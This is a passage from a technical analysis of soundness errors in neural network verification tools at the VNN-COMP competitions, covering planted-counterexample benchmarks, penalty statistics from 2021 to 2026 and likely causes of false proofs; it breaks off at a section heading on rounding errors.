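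If Manino's weights resemble these, most of the 31 verdicts were correct but unproved. The tool may have issued them because it treated a bound of exactly 1 as lower than 1, either directly or through rounding. The same error would produce a false proof on any satisfiable formula that SuperSimple's attack had missed. The tool got no credit on 16 satisfiable formulas, enough to account for all 14 penalties. This explanation is inferred from totals, and the result files that the organisers publish for each tool should show whether it is correct.

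Eight tools found accepted counterexamples for all 50 satisfiable formulas, so the usual comparison between tools could have exposed a false proof even without the known answers. The known answers are more useful to a developer working alone, who can run the 100 instances before the competition and find mistakes without other tools' results.

### Training a network to be wrong at one point

Most verifiers begin with an attack that searches for a counterexample, so a property with an easy counterexample never reaches the code that produces proofs. To test that code, Zhou and colleagues needed false properties with counterexamples that attacks would miss. Several of these researchers also work on α,β-CROWN.

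For each network, they drew 20 random points, gave each a random label of 0 or 1, and allowed every input value to change by at most ε. The property to verify is that the label stays the same throughout the permitted range. For ten of the points, they planted a counterexample by randomly moving every input value up or down by 98% to 100% of ε and giving the result the opposite label. The other ten points received no counterexample, because otherwise developers would know that every unsat verdict on the benchmark is wrong.

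Training then minimises the sum of two losses. The first makes the network wrong at the planted points. For one planted point it is

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + 0.01),

where s_right is the score of the correct label and s_wrong the score of the planted one. If the scores are 2.00 and 1.99, the loss is 0.02. It reaches zero once the planted label leads by 0.01, and training then stops pushing. An ordinary loss would keep widening the lead, which, according to Zhou and colleagues, made the counterexamples easier for attacks to find.

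The second loss trains the network to classify all other inputs correctly. In each of the 5,000 passes through the data, an attack with up to 150 random starts and 150 steps per start searches the permitted range around each of the 20 points for misclassified inputs. Training then uses the inputs the attack returns, with their correct labels. The two losses conflict, and correcting the network at one input often makes it misclassify inputs it had learned earlier. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on the attack's results from the last 300 passes at once.

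They checked whether both devices were necessary on four versions of a small convolutional network, with five training runs for each setting. On average, between 5.8 and 10 of the ten planted counterexamples stayed hidden with the cap on the lead, and at most 1.2 without it. When training used the results of only the last pass or the last ten passes, none stayed hidden.

Zhou and colleagues put the final networks through a harder test, attacking every range with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. They dropped a planted instance if any attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. None of the ten in one network with average pooling remained, and only one remained in another network.

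The collection has 26 networks in nine designs. The designs include fully connected and convolutional networks, one with average pooling (a layer that replaces small patches of numbers with their averages), versions that use the smooth functions tanh and sigmoid instead of ReLU, and vision transformers. All the networks are tiny by current standards, with 10, 25 or 75 inputs.

The planted counterexamples are hard to find because they occupy very little space. In one of the average-pooling networks, whose 25 inputs can each vary over an interval of length 1, the nearest correctly classified input was on average about 0.00026 away from the counterexample. A cube extending that far from the counterexample in every direction would fill about 1 part in 10⁸² of the permitted range.

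### The verifiers that proved false properties

Zhou and colleagues ran four verifiers on these networks with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. They tested α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two modes, one splitting on neurons and one splitting the input range, and Marabou in its 2023 and 2024 competition versions. An unsat verdict on any of the 206 planted instances is a false proof.

| Verifier | Planted instances tried | False proofs | Networks concerned |
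|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 206 | 7 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 206 | 10 | average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 206 | 4 | average pooling |
| Marabou 2023 | 206 | 29 | vision transformers (19), tanh (10) |
| Marabou 2024 | 186 | 0 | none |
| PyRAT | 186 | 0 | none |

The last two did not support the vision transformers, which accounts for the 20 missing instances.

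When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported the same ten false properties as proved. The fault was in the library that both tools use to compute bounds, and its developers have since corrected it. In the competition, the matching results would have appeared to confirm each other.

The experiment cast doubt on Marabou's perfect result on the 2023 vision transformers. Marabou claimed to prove 19 of 20 planted transformer instances, each of which has a known input that breaks the property. It also claimed to prove all 20 ordinary transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT proved none of them. Zhou and colleagues mark those 20 proofs as probably unsound too. Some of the 20 properties may be true, but Marabou's claims are no evidence of that, because it also claimed to prove almost every property known to be false.

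A zero in the table is weak evidence of soundness if the verifier proved few ordinary instances, since a tool that always ran out of time would also score zero. PyRAT and Marabou 2024 proved none of the ordinary instances on the average-pooling and tanh networks, so they had little opportunity to give a false proof there. The zeros are stronger evidence on the plain ReLU networks without pooling, where most of the verifiers proved a fair share of the ordinary instances and none gave a false proof on the 137 planted ones.

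Zhou and colleagues also introduced faults into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large a fault had to be for the benchmark to reveal it. They tested two kinds of fault on four convolutional networks. For the first, they shrank the input range, and the bounds inside the network, towards the values at the original point. The first false proof appeared only after they had shrunk them by 26% to 50%, depending on the network and the verifier. For the second, they discarded a random share of the new cases in each round of branch and bound, and no false proof appeared until that share reached 38% to 45%.

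The SoundnessBench paper counts both experiments as successes because the benchmark did eventually reveal the damage, but the damage had to be large. On these networks, a verifier that discarded a third of its cases unexamined would have passed. So would a verifier that shrank the input range by 3%, even though this excludes the planted counterexamples, which lie in the outermost 2%. This is probably because these small networks are hard to verify, so a damaged tool still runs out of time before it reaches a verdict. A pass on SoundnessBench is therefore good evidence against gross errors, such as bounds that are wrong for a whole type of layer, but weak evidence against subtle ones.

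### SoundnessBench in the competition

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the 2026 competition version. It has 60 instances on two networks, a plain feedforward one and a residual one, in which some layers also pass their input on unchanged. Ladner and colleagues describe the instances as synthetic and say that some contain counterexamples designed to be hard for standard attacks to find.

| Tool | Accepted proofs | Accepted counterexamples | Penalties |
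|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Five tools each finished with exactly 14 proofs. The simplest explanation is that 14 of the properties are true and the other 46 are false. If so, none of the accepted proofs is wrong, and α,β-CROWN solved everything except one false property, where a penalty put it behind Vibecheck. NeuralSAT's eight penalties brought its score to −930, which counts as zero. As with SAT ReLU, the report doesn't show whether these nine penalties were for false proofs or faulty witnesses.

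SuperSimple found no counterexamples here, although its standard attack found more than a thousand on the other benchmarks, so the planted points were well hidden from plain attacks. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck found 39. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark and knew how the counterexamples were hidden, so it could have designed a search to find them. Nothing in the report indicates that it did, and Vibecheck's developers at Stony Brook did nearly as well without being involved in the benchmark. A team that competes on its own test of soundness is still in an awkward position, although proposing the test didn't protect α,β-CROWN from a penalty.

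The organisers also made little use of the known answers. The 2026 rules contain no exception for these two benchmarks, so a false proof would have earned the usual 10 points if no tool had found the planted point. Ladner and colleagues write that they will explore using known answers as the ground truth in future.

That change would be simple. The proposer would give the organisers a sealed list of planted inputs before the run, and the organisers would replay each one in the reference environment and use it as a counterexample against any tool that reported unsat. A proposer who also competes would still know the answers, so it would be better if the organisers trained the final networks themselves from the published code. This is less of a problem for SAT ReLU, because Manino had no tool in the 2026 competition.

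### Easy counterexamples left in CIFAR100

Some benchmarks of ordinary image classifiers include an easier check for incorrect verdicts. For CIFAR100, a set of 200 instances on two large classifiers, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that simple linear bounds could verify but deliberately kept some with known adversarial examples. Ladner and colleagues report that these make up around 18% of the set and were kept for "potentially identifying unsound results". For the vision transformers, the same team had removed almost all images with known adversarial examples.

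In 2026 five tools found counterexamples on 33 of the 200 instances (16.5%), and no tool received a penalty on the benchmark. This rules out the crudest failures, such as reporting unsat on every instance, which would have lost a tool 150 points on each of the 33.

However, the check hardly tests the proof code. SuperSimple's basic attack found counterexamples for all 33, so a tool with a similar attack and badly wrong bounds could answer these instances correctly and still give false proofs on images whose counterexamples are harder to find.

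Developers can make the same instances a much better test by turning off the attack. The verifier then has to compute bounds for properties known to be false, and the networks have millions of parameters, unlike the small ones in SoundnessBench. It can correctly find a counterexample while splitting, return unknown or time out. If it reports unsat, its bounds or its splitting must be wrong.

### What these benchmarks leave untested

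Zhou and colleagues found bugs only in the handling of average pooling, tanh and vision transformers. The 2026 competition version contains none of these. Its networks use only fully connected and convolutional layers, ReLU and reshaping, because mainstream verifiers widely support them. SAT ReLU is even more limited, with a single fully connected hidden layer. Neither benchmark could have revealed the bugs in the original study, and neither helps check ACT's 200 uncontested proofs for vision transformers.

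Keeping to common layers lets more tools take part, and a tool can't make a mistake on a network it can't read. But faults are more likely in rarely used code than in the ReLU and convolution code that every team runs on most benchmarks. A better compromise might be a separate small set of networks for each type of layer, with every tool tested on the sets its developers say it supports. Zhou and colleagues' original collection is already grouped by network design in this way, and they suggest extending it whenever several verifiers start supporting a new architecture.

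The small size of the networks is a harder problem. Zhou and colleagues defend it by comparing their networks to the simple artificial inputs used to test software in fuzzing, and add that verifiers would mostly time out on larger networks. This is a good defense when the faults are in the mathematics of a layer, since those appear at any size. It is weaker for faults that depend on scale, such as rounding errors that build up over many layers or code that mishandles data too large for the graphics card's memory.

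Planted counterexamples also become less useful over time. Training hides them only from attacks that existed at the time, and a developer who knows the networks can adapt an attack to them. Once a tool's attack finds a planted point, the instance no longer tests the tool's proofs. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks with any stronger attack that appears in a verifier. SAT ReLU is easier to renew because anyone can generate new formulas, but a tool could recognise the structure of these networks and try whole-number inputs.

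Another benchmark from the 2026 competition, ReluSplitter from George Mason University, suggests a way to get known answers on more realistic networks. It rewrites the network in an existing instance into one that computes the same function but is harder to verify. The goal was to create harder problems, but the rewriting also preserves the answer. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x + 2) for x between −1 and 1 is always on, so its output is x + 2. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) + 2 gives the same output with two neurons that both switch at zero, so a verifier has to deal with two cases instead of one.

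A counterexample for the original network is also a counterexample for the rewritten one, apart from rounding. A developer can therefore take any instance with an accepted counterexample, rewrite the network in many ways and run the verifier on each version with its attack switched off. Even when the answer is unknown, the verifier must never report sat on one version and unsat on another. This test needs no training or planted points, and it works on any network with ReLU neurons.

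## The record of incorrect results from 2021 to 2026

A planted counterexample can expose a false proof even if no other tool competes. In VNN-COMP, nearly all recorded errors were found because a tool's counterexample failed when replayed or a competing tool refuted a proof. Kaulen et al. and Ladner et al. list the yearly counts under the heading "Incorrect Results (or Missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. A false proof and a correct sat verdict with an unusable counterexample each add one to that count.

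### Six editions

The last column of the table lists individual cases for 2021 to 2024 and the regular track total for 2025 and 2026.

| Edition | What made a verdict incorrect | Points lost | Errors on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | every other tool that answered disagreed | 100 | Marabou: 26 on verivital |
| 2022 | an unsat refuted by a valid counterexample, or a sat without one | 100 | CGDTest: at least 18, of which 15 on the Collins component-lifetime networks; α,β-CROWN: 1 on the same networks |
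| 2023 | the same, with outputs recomputed | 150 | NNV: 41 on YOLO, an object-detection benchmark |
| 2024 | the same as 2023 | 150 | Marabou's unsound vision transformer proofs, in a footnote |
| 2025 | zero tolerance (official), or 0.000001 | 150 | 62, or 495 with the tolerance |
| 2026 | exact inputs, near misses on outputs can't refute a proof | 150 | 1,135 |

The number of tools fell from thirteen in 2021 to seven in 2023 and was thirteen again in 2026. The regular track grew from 2,699 instances in 2025 to 3,373 in 2026, so the organisers had more answers to check.

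The organisers probably carried the footnote in the 2024 row over from the 2023 report, because the benchmarks that Brix and colleagues list for Marabou in 2024 don't include the vision transformers. No edition's count includes these proofs.

### The 2026 penalties

All 1,135 penalties in 2026 were in the regular track. In the table below, a tool's answers are the verdicts the organisers accepted plus the ones they penalised.

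| Tool | Penalties | Answers | Penalties per 1,000 answers | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 1,209 | 790 | 17 benchmarks, 661 of them on safeNLP |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,731 | 34 | safeNLP 86, SoundnessBench 8 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,436 | 40 | safeNLP 54, malbeware 2, ACAS Xu 1, cersyve 1 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,565 | 8.9 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 1,568 | 6.4 | dist_shift 7, ACAS Xu 3 |
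| SobolBox | 2 | 561 | 3.6 | cgan2026 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,777 | 0.6 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,165 | 0.3 | SoundnessBench |

Ranking the verifiers by penalties per answer gives a different order from ranking them by total penalties. NeuralSAT has more penalties than nnenum, but its rate is lower because it gave almost twice as many answers. SobolBox has only two penalties, yet its rate is about six times CORA's.

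NeuralSAT gave 34 incorrect answers per 1,000 overall, but the errors were concentrated in two benchmarks. On safeNLP, 8.2% of its answers were incorrect, and on SoundnessBench, 8 of 35 were. It gave 1,647 answers on the other benchmarks without a penalty, so the overall rate is of little use to a reader who wants to verify an image classifier with NeuralSAT.

SafeNLP accounts for 801 of the 1,135 penalties. Without Agate's penalties, it accounts for 140 of the remaining 180, or 78%, although it has only 32% of the track's instances. Its share is high because the benchmark is large, with 1,080 instances, so a tool with one faulty component can repeat the same mistake hundreds of times. At the same error rate on 60 instances, nnenum would have had 3 penalties instead of 54. The benchmark isn't unusually difficult, since α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved every instance and ten of the thirteen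 tools had no penalty there.

Counting the pairs of a tool and a benchmark with at least one penalty is steadier than counting penalties. Of the 29 such pairs in 2026, Agate accounts for 17 and the other seven tools in the table for 12. A pair corresponds more closely to a single bug than a penalty does, although one bug can still affect several benchmarks, as it probably did with Agate.

Six regular benchmarks, all containing image networks, had no penalties: cifar100, tinyimagenet, traffic signs, vggnet16, the vision transformers and YOLO. On the last three, however, no tool had an accepted counterexample, so there was no way to refute a false proof. The lack of penalties is therefore not good evidence that tools are most reliable on image networks.

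### Which penalties were for false proofs

The per-instance table in the 2026 report marks every penalty with the same red cross. For example, nnenum's only penalty on ACAS Xu is on instance 49, where seven other tools found a counterexample, but the cross doesn't show whether nnenum claimed a proof or submitted a bad witness. The organisers' csv files should settle such cases, but the totals alone support some conclusions.

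The organisers can only penalise a proof if the property is false. If a tool has more penalties on a benchmark than there are properties that could be false, the extra penalties must be for sat verdicts with unacceptable witnesses. Agate has such extra penalties on three benchmarks, assuming that α,β-CROWN's proofs there are correct.

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved by α,β-CROWN | Could be false | Agate's penalties | Surplus |
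|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ml4acopf (power grids) | 69 | 62 | 7 | 15 | 8 |
| cgan2026 | 21 | 8 | 13 | 18 | 5 |
| nn4sys (computer systems) | 194 | 194 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Agate reported a violation on at least 14 properties that another tool had proved. Its developer describes a bug that corrupted the witnesses of real counterexamples, but that bug alone would not explain a reported violation of a true property.

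The other 941 penalties were probably for real violations reported with faulty counterexamples. On the Collins component-lifetime networks, 17 properties are false and 45 are true. Agate received 17 penalties there and had no accepted proofs. If it had received those penalties for claiming to prove the false properties, it would surely have claimed to prove some of the true ones too, and the organisers would have credited those proofs.

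By the same reasoning, two older groups of penalties seem to come from rejected witnesses. In 2025 SobolBox had 33 penalties on SAT ReLU and no accepted proof, although half of that benchmark's 100 formulas are unsatisfiable. In 2023 NNV lost 6,150 points for 41 penalties on YOLO, exactly 150 each, so it had no accepted answer there either. No tool had an accepted counterexample on YOLO in 2025 or 2026.

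For NeuralSAT's 86 penalties on safeNLP, the previous year offers a comparison.

| safeNLP | False properties | NeuralSAT's accepted counterexamples | Penalties | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 647 | 645 | 0 | 645 |
| 2026 | 662 | 573 | 86 | 659 |

NeuralSAT's 86 penalties were much more likely rejected witnesses than false proofs. False proofs would mean that its attack missed about one violation in eight in 2026, although SuperSimple's basic attack missed none, while rejected witnesses would mean that NeuralSAT found nearly every violation in both 2025 and 2026. nnenum's 54 penalties fit the same pattern less closely. It had 636 accepted counterexamples in 2025 and 579 in 2026, or 633 with the penalties included.

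If these readings are right, 1,081 of the 1,135 penalties were for correct sat verdicts that the tool failed to document, and another 14 were for false alarms. Any false proofs that the organisers caught in 2026 are among the remaining 40. The largest group that looks like false proofs is SuperSimple's 14 penalties on SAT ReLU.

Penalties are a poor way to rank tools for an engineer who plans to rely on unsat verdicts, because a tool penalized for many rejected witnesses may prove properties reliably. Such a tool still needs fixing, because a user who replays a rejected counterexample will not see the property fail and may dismiss a real violation.

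### Two counts for 2025

Because of the tolerance, 433 proofs were counted as errors in 2025. The benchmark tables for that year show which benchmarks these proofs came from and make it possible to judge some of them.

| Benchmark | Tool | Proofs accepted only under zero tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | SobolBox | 382 |
| cifar100 | NNV | 19 |
| SoundnessBench | CORA | 18 |
| SoundnessBench | NeuralSAT | 12 |
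| metaroom (camera movement) | PyRAT | 2 |

On safeNLP, the official results credit SobolBox with 795 proofs. α,β-CROWN solved every instance and found only 433 properties to be true, and four other tools each had between 636 and 647 accepted counterexamples. SobolBox therefore got credit for nearly twice as many proofs as there were true properties, yet the official count shows only 21 errors for it. The count of 403 under the tolerance is far more believable.

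NNV's results on cifar100 are just as odd. α,β-CROWN had accepted counterexamples on 29 of the 200 instances, so the property could hold on at most 171. NNV reported unsat on all 171 and on 19 of the 29. α,β-CROWN proved 100, the next highest number. NNV's verdicts may come from its statistical method.

With the tolerance, NNV had −1,140 points on this benchmark. Under zero tolerance, it finished first with 1,900 points, and α,β-CROWN's score dropped to 67.9. α,β-CROWN finished 33.1 points short of a perfect overall score, and it lost 32.1 of those points on this benchmark.

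The competition accepted counterexamples from α,β-CROWN for all 50 instances of SoundnessBench, a benchmark built to expose false proofs. In the official results, CORA still received credit for 18 proofs and NeuralSAT for 12. These proofs, which the counterexamples contradict, earned CORA a score of 36 and raised NeuralSAT's from 60 to 84.

These witnesses failed the exact check by less than a millionth. It would be a strange coincidence if hundreds of sentence classifications and 19 images all came this close to the limit without crossing it, so rounding probably put many witnesses slightly outside the input limits. If so, most of the 433 proofs were false. PyRAT's two proofs on metaroom are harder to judge because the permitted camera movements there are tiny.

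For comparing tools, the count of 495 incorrect results is probably more accurate than the official 62, even though using a tolerance can cause correct proofs to be counted as wrong. Under the higher count, SobolBox's error rate rises from 3.7% of its answers to 29%.

The 2026 rules can also leave contradictory verdicts out of the count of incorrect results. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances of an adaptive cruise control benchmark, with 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples. Vibecheck and PyRAT each had 17 accepted counterexamples, so on at least one instance the organisers credited α,β-CROWN with a proof and a rival with a counterexample. No tool lost points, presumably because the rival's witness was valid only within the output tolerance. Either the proof is false or the property holds by a very small margin. Ladner and colleagues do not discuss the case.

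### The same seven tools a year apart

All seven tools that competed in 2025 entered again in 2026, which makes the two years easier to compare. The table uses the official count for 2025.

| Tool | 2025: penalties / answers | 2026: penalties / answers |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 / 2,575 | 1 / 3,165 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 / 2,442 | 94 / 2,731 |
| PyRAT | 0 / 2,092 | 0 / 2,679 |
| CORA | 2 / 1,874 | 1 / 1,777 |
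| nnenum | 0 / 1,596 | 58 / 1,436 |
| SobolBox | 55 / 1,494 | 2 / 561 |
| NNV | 0 / 1,101 | 0 / 1,991 |

The penalty counts for 2025 and 2026 do not support a firm claim about a trend in these tools' reliability, because the organisers changed the check and added eight regular benchmarks between the two years. Together the tools had 62 penalties in 2025, or 495 with the tolerance, and 156 in 2026, so they seem to have become less reliable by the first 2025 figure and much more reliable by the second. The number of pairs of tool and benchmark with errors hardly changed, from seven in 2025 (eleven with the tolerance) to nine in 2026.

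A verifier's number of errors may depend heavily on factors other than its code. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same commit, the identifier of an exact version of the code, for NeuralSAT. If the identifiers are right, the same program made no errors on safeNLP in 2025 and 86 in 2026, and only the instances, the format of the specifications and the organisers' software changed. But teams sometimes forget to update their tool descriptions. Brix and colleagues and Kaulen and colleagues also list identical commits for CORA in 2024 and 2025, although its developers describe a different method of analysis in the second year.

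SobolBox's penalties fell from 55 in 2025 to 2 in 2026 for two separate reasons. It improved on SAT ReLU, going from 10 accepted counterexamples and 33 penalties to 49 accepted counterexamples and no penalties. On safeNLP, its penalties fell from 21 to none because it stopped reporting proofs, which was the right decision. It had 795 accepted proofs on that benchmark in 2025 and none in 2026.

nnenum moved in the opposite direction. In 2025 it gave 976 answers on safeNLP without an error, and a year later it had 54 penalties in 895 answers. Its developers had changed how it handles some types of layer in between, so a clean result in one edition says little about the next version of a tool.

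Comparisons that go back further are weaker still. Marabou's 26 errors in 2021 were found by comparing verdicts, not by replaying witnesses. The YOLO benchmark has kept its name since 2023, but NNV's results on it can't be read as a trend. NNV had 41 penalties in 2023. In 2025 it had 71 accepted proofs on 72 instances, more than any other tool. In 2026 it had no result on the benchmark, which in the organisers' tables can mean that it timed out on every instance.

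Over the two years, α,β-CROWN gave 5,740 answers with at most one penalty, and PyRAT gave 4,771 with at most two, whichever count we use for 2025. Errors were clustered in both years. In 2025, safeNLP accounted for 404 of the 495 errors that remain when the tolerance is applied.

### Five tools without a penalty

Vibecheck, PyRAT, Bright, NNV and n2v finished 2026 without a penalty. This is strong evidence that their sat verdicts were correct, because the organisers replayed every counterexample these tools submitted and rejected none. They accepted 1,161 from Vibecheck alone.

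The record is a much weaker test of the tools' proofs. A tool that has found a counterexample won't claim a proof, so its proof code is tested only on the false properties that its attack missed. We can estimate the number of these properties in each benchmark by subtracting the number of counterexamples the tool found from the most that any one tool found.

| Tool | Accepted proofs | False properties its attack missed |
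|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | at least 22 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | at least 90 |
| NNV | 1,028 | at least 139 |
| Bright | 1,026 | at least 8 |
| n2v | 632 | at least 90 |

The last column covers only benchmarks on which the tool has results. On these properties, the tool reported no proof that another tool could refute. In most cases it presumably ran out of time or stopped without a verdict.

Bright's clean record on proofs thus rests on as few as eight occasions. A tool that independently gave a false proof on one in four such occasions would still have a 10% chance of making no errors in eight. NNV had at least 139 such occasions. If it had given a false proof on just 2% of them, the organisers would have had about a 94% chance of catching at least one, provided the rival's counterexample was exact.

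These figures favour tools with weak attacks, which leave more false properties for their proof code. α,β-CROWN had more accepted counterexamples than any other tool, and by the same calculation it missed as few as one property on the benchmarks where a rival did better. Its one penalty in 3,165 answers is the lowest rate above zero, but rivals had almost no chance to test its 1,982 proofs.

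## Tracing wrong verdicts to their causes and preventing them

The 2026 result tables list 1,135 penalties but not their causes. Eight teams had tools penalised, and only Agate's team names a bug in the tool descriptions that Ladner and colleagues reprint. For the other tools, readers have to infer the cause from the pattern of errors. Faults can occur anywhere from the code that reads the specification to the script that writes the answer, and many don't involve the verifier's mathematics.

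### A solver that stops without an answer

Many verifiers split a problem into cases and pass some of them to a linear programming solver. The solver looks for the largest output in that case and returns a status and any numbers it has found.

| Solver status | What it means for the case |
|---|---|
| infeasible | no input satisfies the constraints, so the case is proved |
| optimal | proved only if the largest output is below the threshold |
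| infeasible or unbounded | open, because the solver hasn't determined which |
| time limit reached | open |
| numerical trouble | open |

A programmer may test only whether the solver found a solution and treat every other status as a proof, which turns a timeout into an unsat verdict. On the toy network with the false claim y < 0.8, a solver with enough time finds an output of 1 on each half of the input range. If it runs out of time on both halves, the faulty code counts both as proved and reports unsat, although a fifth of the inputs violate the claim.

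Marabou's proofs on the vision transformers are the closest documented case. The solver itself returned "Infeasible", so reading the status carefully would not have prevented the error.

A tool can also lose cases on its own. Branch and bound keeps a list of open cases and reports unsat when the list is empty. If the program runs out of memory on one case and removes it anyway, the list still empties and the tool reports unsat without having resolved that case. Experiments by Zhou and colleagues with randomly discarded cases suggest that such an error can go unnoticed for a long time.

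Timeouts misread as proofs should appear in the results as proofs on instances that strong rivals could not solve. Their run times should also bunch just above a fixed value, because a solver that times out uses its full time allowance. Correct proofs of varying difficulty usually have more varied times. The organisers publish the time of every run, so anyone who doubts a set of uncontested proofs, such as ACT's 200 on the vision transformers, can check for this pattern first.

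### Between the tool and the result file

A short script starts the verifier on each instance and turns its output into one of the permitted answers. Such scripts get less attention than the verifier, and small mistakes in them can affect every instance:

- The script searches the log for the word "sat", which also occurs inside "unsat". Every proof becomes a claimed violation without a witness and costs 150 points.
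- The tool crashes before writing its result, and the script picks up the file left over from the previous instance.
- The script sets the answer to "unsat" at the start and changes it only when the tool reports a counterexample. A crash then counts as a proof.

These are illustrations, but the version of α,β-CROWN entered in 2022 made an equally simple omission. It did not save its counterexample for instance 20 and lost 100 points even though its verdict was correct.

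NNV's 41 penalties on the YOLO benchmark in 2023 may have a similar origin. In the report by Brix and colleagues, NNV's developers do not list YOLO among the six benchmarks they entered, and they write that they used the same approach for every property, without tuning for individual benchmarks. Their description does not explain the penalties. If the organisers ran NNV on a benchmark that its developers had never tried, a default in the script could have decided the answer.

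A misread specification would explain the pattern equally well. On YOLO, the property holds if at least one predicted box still identifies the object, so a counterexample has to make every box fail. A program that accepts an input when only one box fails will find apparent counterexamples almost everywhere, and nearly all of them will prove invalid when replayed. Either mistake would produce a long run of penalties with no accepted answer.

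### Counterexamples damaged after the search

Agate's developer, David Shriver, traces many of its 955 penalties to a last-minute bug in the code that processes a counterexample after the attack finds it. By his description, Agate combines the network and the property into a new model and searches for an input that satisfies it, so this code may need to translate the result to fit the original network.

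Such an error could happen in the toy network if the new model takes an input t between 0 and 1, with x = 2t − 1. For the claim y < 0.8, the attack finds t = 0.05, which corresponds to x = −0.9 and gives y = 0.9. If the program writes 0.05 into the witness file instead of −0.9, the replay gives y = 0.05 and the organisers reject a correct verdict. Shriver doesn't say which step of the processing failed.

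The organisers accepted 254 of Agate's proofs but rejected all of the hundreds of counterexamples it reported. A tool with a weak attack would have reported few violations.

The penalties for NeuralSAT and nnenum on safeNLP are harder to explain, and Ladner and colleagues give no cause for either. Most were probably for reporting real violations with unacceptable witnesses. NeuralSAT had none of these penalties in 2025, apparently with the same code.

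One explanation that fits is that both tools took counterexamples from a linear programming solver and the new input check rejected them. Such solvers compute with rounded numbers, so they normally accept a point that misses a constraint by a tiny amount, often about a millionth. A counterexample taken from the solver can therefore lie slightly outside the permitted input range. The 2025 scoring seems to have given points for such counterexamples, while the 2026 rules penalise them. This would also explain why the other NeuralSAT witnesses were accepted, since an ordinary attack can easily keep its inputs inside the limits.

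The evidence for this explanation is circumstantial. NNV and n2v also solve linear programs and had no penalties on safeNLP, although they may take their witnesses from sampling or attacks. Anyone with the rejected witness files could test the explanation by moving each input back inside its limits and running the network again. If most of the outputs still violate the property, the fix is a single line of code that moves the input back inside its limits before the tool returns its verdict.

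NeuralSAT's other eight penalties, on SoundnessBench, may have a different cause. In 2025 it claimed to prove 12 properties on that benchmark for which α,β-CROWN found counterexamples. If the same version ran in both years, some of the eight penalties could be for false proofs caused by a fault that was already there.

### Specifications that two programs read differently

VNN-LIB 1.0 was a subset of SMT-LIB, a language for general logic solvers. Tool developers found it easy to parse, but it had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. According to Ladner and colleagues, each team therefore wrote its own parser, and these parsers differed subtly in what they accepted.

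Whether a misreading leads to a false proof depends on what it does to the set of possible counterexamples.

| Misreading | Set of counterexamples | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| drops one part of an "and" | grows | false alarm |
| drops one part of an "or" | shrinks | false proof |
| reads "or" as "and" | shrinks | false proof |
| reads "at least" as "more than" | loses its edge | false proof at the limit |
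| reads "more than" as "at least" | gains an edge | false alarm at the limit |

Misreadings that enlarge the set are less dangerous than those that shrink it. If the larger set contains no counterexample, neither does the smaller one, so an unsat verdict remains correct. A sat verdict may be wrong, but replaying the counterexample against the original specification will reveal the error. A misreading that shrinks the set can produce a wrong unsat verdict, which comes with no counterexample to replay.

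A developer can use this when a parser doesn't support a condition. If the condition is one part of an "and", the tool can ignore it and still report unsat. If it is one part of an "or", the tool must return unknown unless it finds a counterexample in the parts it can parse. Agate's parser, for example, did not support strict inequalities such as "greater than" when Shriver submitted it. His description doesn't include how the tool handled them.

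The limits of version 1.0 also led benchmark proposers to alter the networks. The format could not express a condition that relates outputs to inputs, so the proposers of LinearizeNN, a benchmark about steering aircraft on a taxiway, added a connection that copies the inputs into the output. The format also had no trigonometric functions, so the proposers of the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf added a component that calculates how far a predicted solution violates the physical constraints. If the added layers contain a mistake, a verifier can prove its result correctly for the altered network and still give a misleading answer. Comparing tools would not reveal the mistake, because they all receive the same file.

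Version 2.0 has a formal grammar, strict types, and parsers for C++, Python, Julia and OCaml. It also supports nonlinear operations, so proposers will have less reason to build a property into the network. A shared parser removes differences in how tools parse properties, but a bug in it would affect every tool that uses it.

The change was only partial in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that tools could read most version 2.0 specifications and fell back to version 1.0 for anything unknown, so the old parsers are still in use. Because every regular benchmark came in both versions, a developer can check for errors by running a tool on both files for the same instance. If one run returns sat and the other unsat, the tool or one of the files contains an error. The organisers plan to use only version 2.0 next year, together with its standard command-line format, which could also replace some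 of the teams' scripts.

### Wrong bounds for an operator

Each type of layer needs its own rule for computing bounds, and a rule that is correct for one can be wrong for another. For ReLU, a straight line between the function's values at the two ends of the input range is never below the function within that range. This line gave the upper bound (z + 1)/2 for the toy network.

The same rule fails for tanh, an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. For inputs z from −1 to 2, the line runs from −0.762 to 0.964 and has the value 0.389 at z = 1. But tanh(1) is 0.762, so a verifier that uses this line as an upper bound could wrongly conclude that the neuron stays below 0.5 at z = 1.

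SoundnessBench exposed real errors of this general type, including Marabou's on tanh networks. The tanh line above is an example and does not reconstruct Marabou's bug.

A wrong rule for an operator should produce false proofs only on networks that contain that operator. Tools that share the faulty code should fail on the same instances, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT did on average pooling. These patterns are easier to spot in a results table if each benchmark contains one unusual layer, but most competition benchmarks do not.

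### Rounding errors in a proof

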